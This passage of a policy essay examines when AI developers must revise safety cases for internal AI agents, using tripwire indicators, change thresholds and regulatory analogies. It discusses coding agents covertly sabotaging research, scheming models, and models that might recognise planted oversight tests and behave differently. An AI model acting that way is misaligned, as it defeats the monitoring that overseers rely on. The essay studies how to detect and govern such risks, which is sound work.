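A safety performance indicator makes such a concern measurable. Denney and Pai define it as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events the measurement covers. The developer of the coding agent might plant 20 harmless test changes a month and require engineers to catch at least 18. If they caught only 15, the developer would have to re-examine the claim about human review.

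Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a safeguard disengages the network when the aircraft drifts too far from the centreline. In their illustrative figures, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests before the system enters service. Their indicator is at most two failures in ten taxi operations under the same conditions.

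Operators then delay the safeguard so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. It now fails the original requirement four times in ten, which breaches the indicator. Denney and Pai combine the new results with the old ones and recalculate the chance that an aircraft leaves the side of the runway. It rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, roughly 1.49 times the original figure, but the official risk category is still "low". Next, the operators accept larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking also starts later. The chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original figure and above the approved limit. This could happen before any aircraft has left the runway.

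The indicator gave a warning after the first change, when the overall conclusion was still true, only because the operators kept counting failures against the original requirement. Denney and Pai insist that the metric should stay the same even when operators relax the safeguard. An AI developer could easily get this wrong by deciding that small code changes no longer need human review, and then reporting that engineers reviewed every change that required it. The figure would be 100% both before and after the decision.

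In 2015, Denney and two colleagues proposed connecting this kind of monitoring to the safety argument, under the name "dynamic safety cases". Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024). According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal's two main parts are "Checkable Safety Arguments", which tie the claims in a safety case to the current state of the system, and safety performance indicators, which supply live measurements. When these show that a claim may no longer hold, a management system helps staff revise the case and automates part of the work. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety-case template for cyber risks.

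Lee and colleagues have since built on this work by classifying the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, based on a review of 112 studies. They also try to specify which of these are likely to change and what evidence should prompt an update. They tested their templates on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a frontier developer's internal agents. A demonstration on a template can show that claims and measurements fit together, but not how often the alarms would go off at a company that changes its models every week, or whether staff would still pay attention to them after a few months.

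Indicators are harder to choose for AI sabotage than for aircraft safety because sabotage can go undetected, while an aircraft leaving the runway is hard to miss. If a developer finds no sabotage, the agent could be harmless or very good at hiding it. Indicators for internal AI use should therefore measure how well the safeguards work, for example with planted test changes, and give little weight to the absence of known harm. Even then, a model that can recognise planted changes might treat them differently from real ones.

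Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome tripwires. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a system is safe at deployment, whereas other industries maintain the case from early design until the system goes out of service. A case that nobody revisits can become "paper safety", an exercise in confirming what the company has already decided. But they also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards. A tripwire is a fixed number, so it could become one if staff came to treat 18 catches out of 20 as proof of safety. The developer should use it only to decide when to reconsider the safety case.

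### Why a vague safety case never fails

A change can contradict a safety case only if the case makes specific enough claims. The case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed shows how easily a safety case can be too vague. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both very good stealth and basic situational awareness to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this combination.

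The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett and colleagues found that the case left several of its terms open:

- **Severe harm** has no definition. In another paper, the company wrote that deciding which harms are severe is a matter for society.
- **The system** might be the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.
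- **Internal deployment** might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- **The period of validity** covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit on how much more capable they may be.

Suppose the company had given the model long-term memory and then made it available to every engineer at Google. Both changes plausibly increase the risk, but a reader who took "the system" to mean the language model, and "internal" to mean anywhere inside Google, could say that the case already covered them. With terms this vague, a developer can claim that the old case covers almost any new situation.

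Loose terms also make counter-evidence hard to judge. The argument about stealth relies on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. For their review, Barrett and colleagues had to adopt their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion. Only the CrowdStrike incident meets that definition. Google DeepMind could reject both examples by choosing a higher threshold, since the published case doesn't commit it to any figure.

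The reviewers also called Google DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with most public safety justifications. It named some possible defeaters, but didn't explain why the remaining risk from them was acceptable. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a real decision or had meant it as research. Buhl and colleagues list how to specify the top-level claim as an open question, so the problem isn't limited to Google DeepMind.

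But a rule based on invalidation gives developers an incentive to be vague. A developer that states its model version, permissions and test thresholds will soon have to report that one of them has changed, while a competitor that writes only that its internal use is "adequately safeguarded" may not have to report anything until the quarterly deadline. The guide by Delaney and colleagues leaves some room for this, since it asks developers to argue that internal use doesn't add "meaningfully" to the risk from publicly available AI. Unless the developer says how much is meaningful and which public systems it means, a later reader can't tell when the claim has become false.

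The rule already requires a developer with no safety case to write one. A regulator could treat a case as missing if it doesn't identify any change or finding that would count against it. Developers would only have to state which version of the model the case covers, what the model may do, who may use it and which test results would make them withdraw the conclusion. They wouldn't have to solve the open problem of how to word a perfect safety claim.

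## How large must a change be to count as significant?

Developers adjust their internal models constantly, so a rule for updating reports has to specify which changes matter. The two proposals from April 2026 rely mostly on imprecise words: Delaney and colleagues write "substantially" more capable or riskier, and Charnock and colleagues write "significant" change. Laws are imprecise too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models already on sale, finds that terms such as "material change" rarely come with a clear threshold.

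### Five tests tried on three changes

Suppose the invented company makes three changes in one quarter. It replaces its coding agent with a much stronger model, lets the agent write to stored training data, and swaps the model that screens the agent's work for a cheaper one. All three could matter. The table shows which changes the company would have to report under each of five possible tests.

| Test | Stronger model | Write access to training data | Cheaper screening model |
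| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute has grown by a set multiple | Yes, if it grew enough | No | No |
| A benchmark or index score has jumped | Probably | No | No |
| The model has crossed a capability threshold | Only if there is one nearby | No | No |
| The model has a new kind of use | No | Perhaps | No |
| The change affects the safety argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A compute multiple lets a developer plan the report, because the developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But it misses changes that use no training compute, such as giving a model write access or switching to a cheaper screening model. Abraham and Bucknall similarly object that the indicative compute threshold for modified models in the European Commission's guidelines mainly suits fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and doesn't address many changes to the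 system around the model.

Benchmark scores are closer to what the safety case is about, but they stop being useful once models do very well, because a model that already solves 95% of the tasks can't gain another ten points. Charnock and colleagues warn that two benchmarks they recommend for AI research and software engineering may be approaching this stage. A fixed score can be used to decide when to start a safety programme but not when to renew a report, because a model line passes it only once. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an example from the coding company Magic, which promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% on a benchmark called LiveCodeBench.

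Capability thresholds describe abilities that a developer has named in advance as dangerous, and they tend to be far apart. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the next was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Under a test based on these thresholds, a model could improve a great deal between the two without the company having to report anything.

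It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Other developers leave a buffer by acting before a model reaches the threshold, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks differ in these buffers too.

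A test based on new uses is easier to apply. Charnock and colleagues list six kinds of privileged task, including machine learning engineering and generating training data. If a developer reported the first time a model did each kind, it would file at most six such reports per model. But the categories are so broad that machine learning engineering covers both tidying training code and designing whole training runs. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether their models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A move from one band to the next could be an extra trigger, showing when an old use had become much more autonomous.

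Only the last test covers all three changes, provided the safety case specifies the agent, its permissions and the screening model. OpenAI has used a version of this test. According to *Common Elements*, its policy covers any significant deployment change that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". But two honest engineers could disagree about whether a report is still reasonably applicable.

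### Can a developer make the judgement more mechanical?

Developers can limit such disagreement by recording in advance what each piece of evidence depends on. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives an invented example with four pieces of evidence. A small edit to the prompt leaves all four intact. After a major change to the model, one is invalid, one needs a new test and one needs a review. The fourth, a drill that measures how quickly staff detect a problem, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model. The developer's workload therefore depends on how much evidence relies on the part that changed, not on the number of changes.

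This is a sensible way to find the affected parts of a safety case, but it doesn't settle how large a change must be to count as significant. Someone still has to decide whether an update is minor or major. In the same example, a minor model update leads to one new test and one review but no failed claims, while a major update makes one claim fail.

Sorting changes by component doesn't settle which ones are significant either. Delaney and colleagues treat an edit to the system prompt as minor, whereas *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) counts a revised prompt among the changes that reopen the relevant part of an evaluation. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the edit says. An edit that makes the coding agent more polite is harmless, but one telling it to finish tasks without asking permission might not be. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests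 that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the evidence has to support.

Abraham and Bucknall would use several tests at once and attach a different duty to each:

- If a model's capabilities or its refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or it gains a new dangerous capability, the developer evaluates it again in full.
- If its general behaviour drifts beyond a threshold on a large set of prompts, the developer updates the documentation.
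- If the developer changes a component such as a tool, a prompt or a safety classifier, it logs the change within a fixed period.

This approach was designed for models that customers reach over the internet, and its numerical thresholds are only illustrative. Inside a company, a log entry seems too small a response to giving a model write access to training data, which could be more dangerous than a higher test score. But logging every component change would take little effort and would give a later reviewer the full sequence of changes.

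### Anthropic's four-times rule

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, the company first ran a preliminary assessment of each model. If the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, it needed a comprehensive assessment too. A model met this standard in either of two cases:

- It performed better on automated tests in risky domains by an amount equal to at least four times the "effective compute".
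- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines computing power with better training methods. If a company doubles the computing power and also finds a method that helps as much as another doubling, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of fine-tuning and better prompting. A senior official could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The policy required no further testing for changes below the standard, and for those above it, the company aimed to finish the tests and decide what they meant within about a month.

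A strength of this rule was that it compared each new model with the last comprehensively assessed one, so smaller increases could add up to trigger a full assessment. If each model has three times the effective compute of the one before, none reaches the fourfold mark relative to its immediate predecessor, but the second new model has nine times the effective compute of the last assessed model and needs the full assessment. The six-month limit was crude, but it covered improvements that the company couldn't measure.

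However, the rule determined when Anthropic had to test a model, not when it had to tell anyone. It concerned only capability, so new permissions would not have triggered it. Outsiders couldn't have checked it because they had no way to calculate effective compute. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

Few other companies have used numbers. *Common Elements* identifies the developer with the sixfold trigger mentioned earlier as Naver, a South Korean company. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Microsoft committed to a first round of tests at least every six months.

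Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Silent Revision*, the nearest counterpart to the fourfold trigger is now a set of risk reports every three to six months, and Anthropic did not mention the trigger's removal in its announcement. The study found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their commitments about triggers and thresholds when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the change.

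Google DeepMind's revised wording removed the number and replaced the fixed baseline, the rates of 2020 to 2024, with "historical rates". There is a fair argument for removing the number, because nobody can measure it well and it suggests more precision than the company has. But changing the baseline could weaken the threshold, because "historical rates" can come to include the recent acceleration that the threshold was supposed to detect.

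### How noise affects a numerical trigger

Even good measurements of AI capability are imprecise. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The uncertainty intervals for successive leading models overlap, so a higher estimate doesn't always mean a more capable model. In June 2026, METR gave three different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they weren't robust. If a rule required a report whenever the time horizon doubled, whether a report was due could depend on which estimate was used.

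Suppose a model solves 60% of coding tasks of a certain type, and its developer must report a rise of five percentage points or more. The developer tests the model now and again next month, each time on 100 new tasks. Because of noise in samples this small, an unchanged model will appear to have gained at least five points about a quarter of the time. A model that really has gained five points will appear to have gained that much only about half the time.

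Waiting until a rise is statistically clear would cause the developer to miss more real changes. It would be better to put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic did with its capability thresholds, and require a report unless the developer can show that the rise was below five points. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, so the developer could almost never show this. With 2,500 tasks, the margin is under three points, and an unchanged model would usually pass. A developer that wanted fewer reports would have a reason to measure more carefully.

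A numerical trigger can also be pointless because progress is fast. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The top score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a developer keeping pace with the frontier would have to report a three-point rise about every eleven weeks, which adds almost nothing to a quarterly deadline. A seven-point threshold would require a report only twice a year. An index is more useful for spotting sudden jumps, such as three points in two weeks.

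A developer can also game a fixed set of tests. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may optimise for the reference tests while their models change in other ways. They think that changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use tests the company hasn't seen, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer must update its safety case when risk has risen by 20%, and it makes two changes a quarter that each raise risk by 9%. Together, the two changes raise risk by about 19%, just under the threshold. If the developer then measures the next quarter's increase from the new, higher level, it can keep raising risk indefinitely without having to update its safety case.

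| Change | Risk (starting level = 1) | Rise since the start of the quarter | Rise since the last full safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.09 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 9% | 30%: new safety case |
| 4 | 1.41 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 9% | 19% |
| 6 | 1.68 | 19% | 30%: new safety case |
| 7 | 1.83 | 9% | 9% |
| 8 | 1.99 | 19% | 19% |

After a year, risk has doubled, but the quarterly comparison has never required an update. If the developer instead compares each change with the last full safety case, it has to write a new case after the third change and another after the sixth.

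Delaney and colleagues' proposed rule could allow the first outcome, because a developer could file a short quarterly report that reaffirms the old safety case and then treat that short report as the "previous report". They clearly don't want this, since they warn of systems that become notably riskier than their "assessed predecessor". The rule should name the last full safety case as the starting point, much as Anthropic's old policy named the last comprehensive assessment. *R-BED* has a similar gap, since its example doesn't model accumulated patches.

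A better starting point doesn't solve everything, because the percentage increase is counted from zero again after each new safety case. The example company from the previous section estimated its yearly risk of sabotage at 0.001 and would accept up to 0.002. After the eight changes in the table, the risk is 0.00199. Another 9% rise would take it over the limit, even though that rise alone is well below 20%.

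The amount of harm a percentage increase represents also depends on the starting level. In discussing thresholds for acceptable risk, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating increases in absolute terms.

An alternative is to require an update whenever the developer has used up half of its *remaining* margin. The company starts with a margin of 0.001, so it must update once risk reaches 0.0015, which happens at the fifth change. The remaining margin is then much smaller, so the next updates come at the seventh and eighth changes. Reports become more frequent as the company approaches its limit, which is when a regulator would most want them. The developer has to state a limit, but not necessarily as a probability. It could use the share of planted test changes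 that its engineers catch, for example.

### Which systems should the developer compare with?

Delaney and colleagues use the developer's own released systems as the comparison for setting scope, the previous report for deciding when to update, and publicly available AI systems and other tools for the safety case itself. The last comparison is a standard of "marginal risk", the difference in risk relative to a baseline. That baseline changes whenever any company releases a more dangerous model.

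Suppose publicly available systems create a 1% chance per year of some large cyberattack, and the invented company's internal model would raise this to 1.3%. That increase of 0.3 percentage points exceeds the 0.2 points the company has said it will accept, so its safety case fails. A competitor then releases a stronger model that raises the public level to 1.2%. If the internal model would still bring the total to 1.3%, the increase is now 0.1 points and the safety case succeeds, although the company has made nothing safer. If the competitor later withdraws its model, the company's marginal risk goes up again, and people inside the company may not notice that its safety claim has become false.

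The larger danger is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose five companies, one after another, each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the public level. Each release meets the standard, but together they raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns about shifting baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk, and calls this approach to open-weight releases a "slippery slope".

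Companies already make such comparisons. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six developers explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere.

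This makes sense in some cases, but it requires the company to know how capable the other model is and how well its developer has protected it, which companies often can't tell from outside. The reasoning also assumes that risk doesn't grow with the number of people using weakly protected models, and that nobody can do more harm by combining two models than by using either one alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also take account of the systems they *expect* from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

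For internal use, comparison with public models suits misuse better than sabotage. An employee who wants help with a cyberattack might turn to a public model instead, so the relevant risk is what the internal model adds. But a competitor's public model has no access to the company's training code, so its availability doesn't make sabotage by the company's own agent any less of a problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a similar distinction, recommending marginal risk mainly where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system going rogue. Delaney and colleagues count expanded access as part of the additional risk, so their approach can accommodate this. The whole risk of sabotage through internal access would then count as marginal risk, and other companies' releases wouldn't change it. But they don't spell this out, so a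 developer could still argue that its agent is no more dangerous than models anyone can buy.

Using a fixed baseline would prevent most of these problems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers make clear whether their baseline excludes modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or includes the riskiest models already available. *Common Elements* shows that fixed baselines are practical. OpenAI measured one biological and chemical threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured a weapons threshold against a world without generative AI.

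An old baseline becomes less realistic over time, and a developer may reasonably argue that a new public model has changed how much risk its own model adds. But it should have to make that argument in a new report. If developers had to state in each safety case which public systems they used for comparison, and on what date, they couldn't silently rely on a competitor's later release to justify a case that had already failed.

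### Missed changes and needless reports

Any threshold will miss some significant changes or require updates for some insignificant ones. If it is too high, the developer keeps relying on safeguards chosen for a weaker model, and its regulator reads an outdated description of the system. Delaney and colleagues note that sabotage of AI research could compound over time and be hard to detect, so a delay of a few months might matter a great deal.

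If the threshold is too low, staff spend time on reports that contain nothing new. Charnock and colleagues note that some of the tests they recommend need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist precise thresholds because these raise compliance costs and expose them to more audits.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Let a full report cost 1 unit and let the harm from missing a significant change cost 100. Suppose that one report in five on such a change would lead someone to prevent the harm. A report is then worth filing if the chance that the change is significant is greater than

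1 ÷ (100 × 0.2) = 5%

The figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of any of them. But they show that if missing a significant change is much worse than filing a needless report, the developer should report many changes that will turn out not to matter. However, if regulators receive so many reports that they read each one less carefully, and only one in twenty leads to action, the break-even chance rises to 20%. A short note that took a tenth of the work would be worth sending at a chance of 0.5%, if people acted on it as often as on a full report.

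A company knows how many hours it has spent on a needless report and can complain to the regulator, but a missed change usually goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. Over time, this will tend to raise thresholds, even if they were about right to begin with.

A developer could reduce both kinds of mistake by deciding first whether to re-examine its safety case and then whether to report, much as Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a comprehensive one was necessary. The developer would have to re-examine the safety case after crude signals such as a jump in test scores, a new privileged task, a wider permission or a certain number of logged changes. The thresholds could be low, because checking a few assumptions takes much less time than writing a report. The developer would then have to report if the argument no longer held, given all the changes since the last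 full safety case. It would also keep a short record of why any check led to no report, which a regulator could later ask to see.

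## How do other industries decide that a change reopens a safety case?

US nuclear plants already use a two-step check of this kind. The operator first screens a proposed change. If the change could make anything worse, the operator then evaluates it in full and records the result. Offshore oil and gas, medical devices and company disclosure have their own tests for when a change requires a new document, and sometimes a regulator's approval.

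### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its operator has analysed. A rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. Under the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would:

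- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a different type of accident possible
- make possible a malfunction with a different result
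- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis

The operator applies this test itself. If it decides that a change needs no approval, it must write down why. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. The operator can skip the full evaluation for changes with no adverse effect, but NRC inspectors have procedures for reviewing those changes too.

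The word "minimal" came out of a disagreement in the 1990s. The older rule required approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which, read literally, included any increase in the probability of an accident. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the commissioners that industry practice differed in places from what NRC staff expected. NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to drop the term "unreviewed safety question" and allow minimal increases, and the Commission adopted the current rule that October. After operators had applied the older rule inconsistently, the NRC gave up a standard close to the stricter of Delaney and colleagues' two wordings, which requires a report for any rise in risk.

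Someone still had to decide how much is minimal. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, put numbers on it in guidance that the NRC endorsed in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). In the final draft of that guidance, NEI (2000) counts an increase as minimal if:

- the frequency of an accident rises by no more than 10%, or stays below one in a million per year
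- the likelihood of a malfunction no more than doubles
- the radiation dose from an accident rises by no more than 10% of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit, and stays within a lower guideline for that type of accident

The dose test compares an increase in dose with the margin remaining below the legal limit. For an accident during fuel handling, the legal limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid, and the guideline is 75. A plant with a calculated dose of 50 rem may let it rise to 70 without approval, because the increase of 20 is less than a tenth of the remaining 250. A plant at 25 rem would need approval to go to 65, even though its final dose would be lower, because the increase of 40 is more than a tenth of the remaining 275.

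The frequency test is weaker against small changes that add up. It measures each increase from the level just before the change, so eight successive rises of 9% could almost double the frequency of an accident without any of them needing approval.

In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional alternative in which an operator could use a numerical risk model to show that any increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal. The limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A change must add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of reactor core damage, and the total yearly chance must stay below 1 in 10,000. The limits for a large early release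 of radioactive material are a tenth of these. The cap on the total would limit how much risk a series of permitted changes could add, but a plant halfway to the cap could make about a hundred changes of the largest permitted size before reaching it.

Even this version leaves much to judgement, because the operator must also maintain adequate safety margins and "defence in depth" (several layers of protection). The committee found little guidance on how to judge either, and recommended that the NRC focus on them in its early audits of "licensee self-approvals". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped to put a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

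### Material changes offshore

Offshore oil and gas installations in Great Britain need a safety case that the regulator has accepted. The operator must revise it when "appropriate", including whenever there is a material change to the installation. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a revision that makes a material change to the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it, and the operator must normally submit it three months ahead.

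The regulations have no general definition of a material change, but they specify that moving a production platform to a new location counts, as does converting it to a non-production installation. The trade body OEUK publishes *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, which quotes the official view that safety cases are "living" documents. The operator must keep copies of the current safety case, review summaries and audit reports, but the required records don't include an explanation of why it judged a change not to be material.

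Work on a well never counts as a material change, although it can cause a major accident. The operator must notify the regulator at least 21 days before drilling starts, or ten days before some smaller jobs, and can't go ahead if the regulator objects. This notice is a useful option between revising the whole safety case and saying nothing. An AI developer could likewise send a short notice when it gives a model a new privileged task, and do a full update only for changes that affect the safety argument.

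The operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. The regulator can also order a review or a revision at any time. If it doesn't accept a revision it ordered, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating.

Separately, if an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce the risk, stopping the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking these measures. The operator therefore has to deal with the danger before it finishes revising the safety case. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day deadline applies only to the report.

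### Approving a range of changes in advance

Many moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a "510(k)", a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it sells a version with a major change in intended use, or with a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. Because the rule covers changes that "could" affect safety, a manufacturer can't assume that a change is exempt just because nobody has measured its effect.

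The manufacturer makes this decision. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to document their reasoning even when they decide that no submission is necessary. The FDA also recommends comparing the changed device with the last version it cleared, so a series of small changes can eventually require a submission. Most of these devices have no regular reporting date on which the manufacturer must review all its changes.

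Under this system, a manufacturer that keeps retraining its software would have to make repeated submissions. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. For AI-enabled software, the FDA expects the plan to include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

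For software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan wouldn't cover releasing a version that finds only 93%, or using the software to look for tumours.

A similar plan could work for parts of an AI developer's internal system. If the company with the coding agent expects to replace its screening model several times a year, it could state in its safety case how many planted test changes any replacement must catch, then log each replacement that passes. Such a plan is much less useful for a next-generation model, because the developer can't describe unexpected abilities in advance, and those abilities may invalidate the safety case.

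### Disclosure without approval

US securities law relies on disclosure instead of approval. Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports, plus a Form 8-K after certain events, usually within four business days. These events include signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, going bankrupt and replacing the auditor. Some events always require a filing, while others require one only if they are "material".

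In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was, and shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger sued. The Court rejected the defendants' argument that merger talks become material only once the parties agree in principle on price and structure. It said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude. For example, a 10% chance of a merger that would double the share price can matter more than a near-certain contract that would barely move it.

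The same weighing suits AI risk, where a developer may have to report a small chance of a very large harm. But a company doesn't have to disclose information just because it is material. The Court noted that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. Companies have that duty for the events listed on Form 8-K.

If a company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its past financial statements because of an error, it must announce this in a Form 8-K. Discovering the error triggers this requirement, even if the business itself hasn't changed. Delaney and colleagues' wording might not cover the equivalent case, where a developer discovers an old gap in its monitoring.

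The other is a material cyberattack. The four days start when the company decides that the attack is material, so a company could gain time by delaying that decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission therefore requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. Similar wording would help with the 14-day rule, which has no clear starting point.

| | Who applies the test? | Does approval come first? | Record of a decision that no update was needed | Fixed backstop |
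| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear plants | The operator | Yes, if the change meets any criterion | Written evaluation, unless the change is screened out | Report on changes at least every 24 months |
| British offshore installations | The operator or owner | Yes, for material changes | None in the list of required records | Thorough review at least every five years |
| US medical devices (510(k)) | The manufacturer | Yes, for significant changes outside an approved plan | FDA guidance tells the manufacturer to document its reasons | None for most devices |
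| US company disclosure | The company | No; the company usually files within four business days of the event | No general requirement | Quarterly and annual reports |

In all four systems, the organisation that wants to make the change also decides whether it counts as important. The proposals for AI take the safety case from industries where a regulator must approve important changes in advance, but their timing resembles securities law, where the company acts and then reports.

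### The Boeing 737 MAX

Requiring approval before a change doesn't help if the regulator never gets an accurate description of it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed a condition based on the forces acting on the aircraft, so a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

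Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind Boeing's hazard assessment had never covered MCAS moving the stabiliser to the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported the same month that Boeing hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. In 2020, the US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't.

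MCAS kept its name and general purpose while its authority grew fourfold. Similarly, when a coding agent gets permission to merge its own changes, people still call it the coding agent and the old assessment still seems to describe it.

Boeing's analysis also relied on pilots to recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against this assumption several years before it gave MCAS more authority. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to let an agent propose more code after a trial in which tired engineers had approved sabotaged code.

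### The Nimrod safety case

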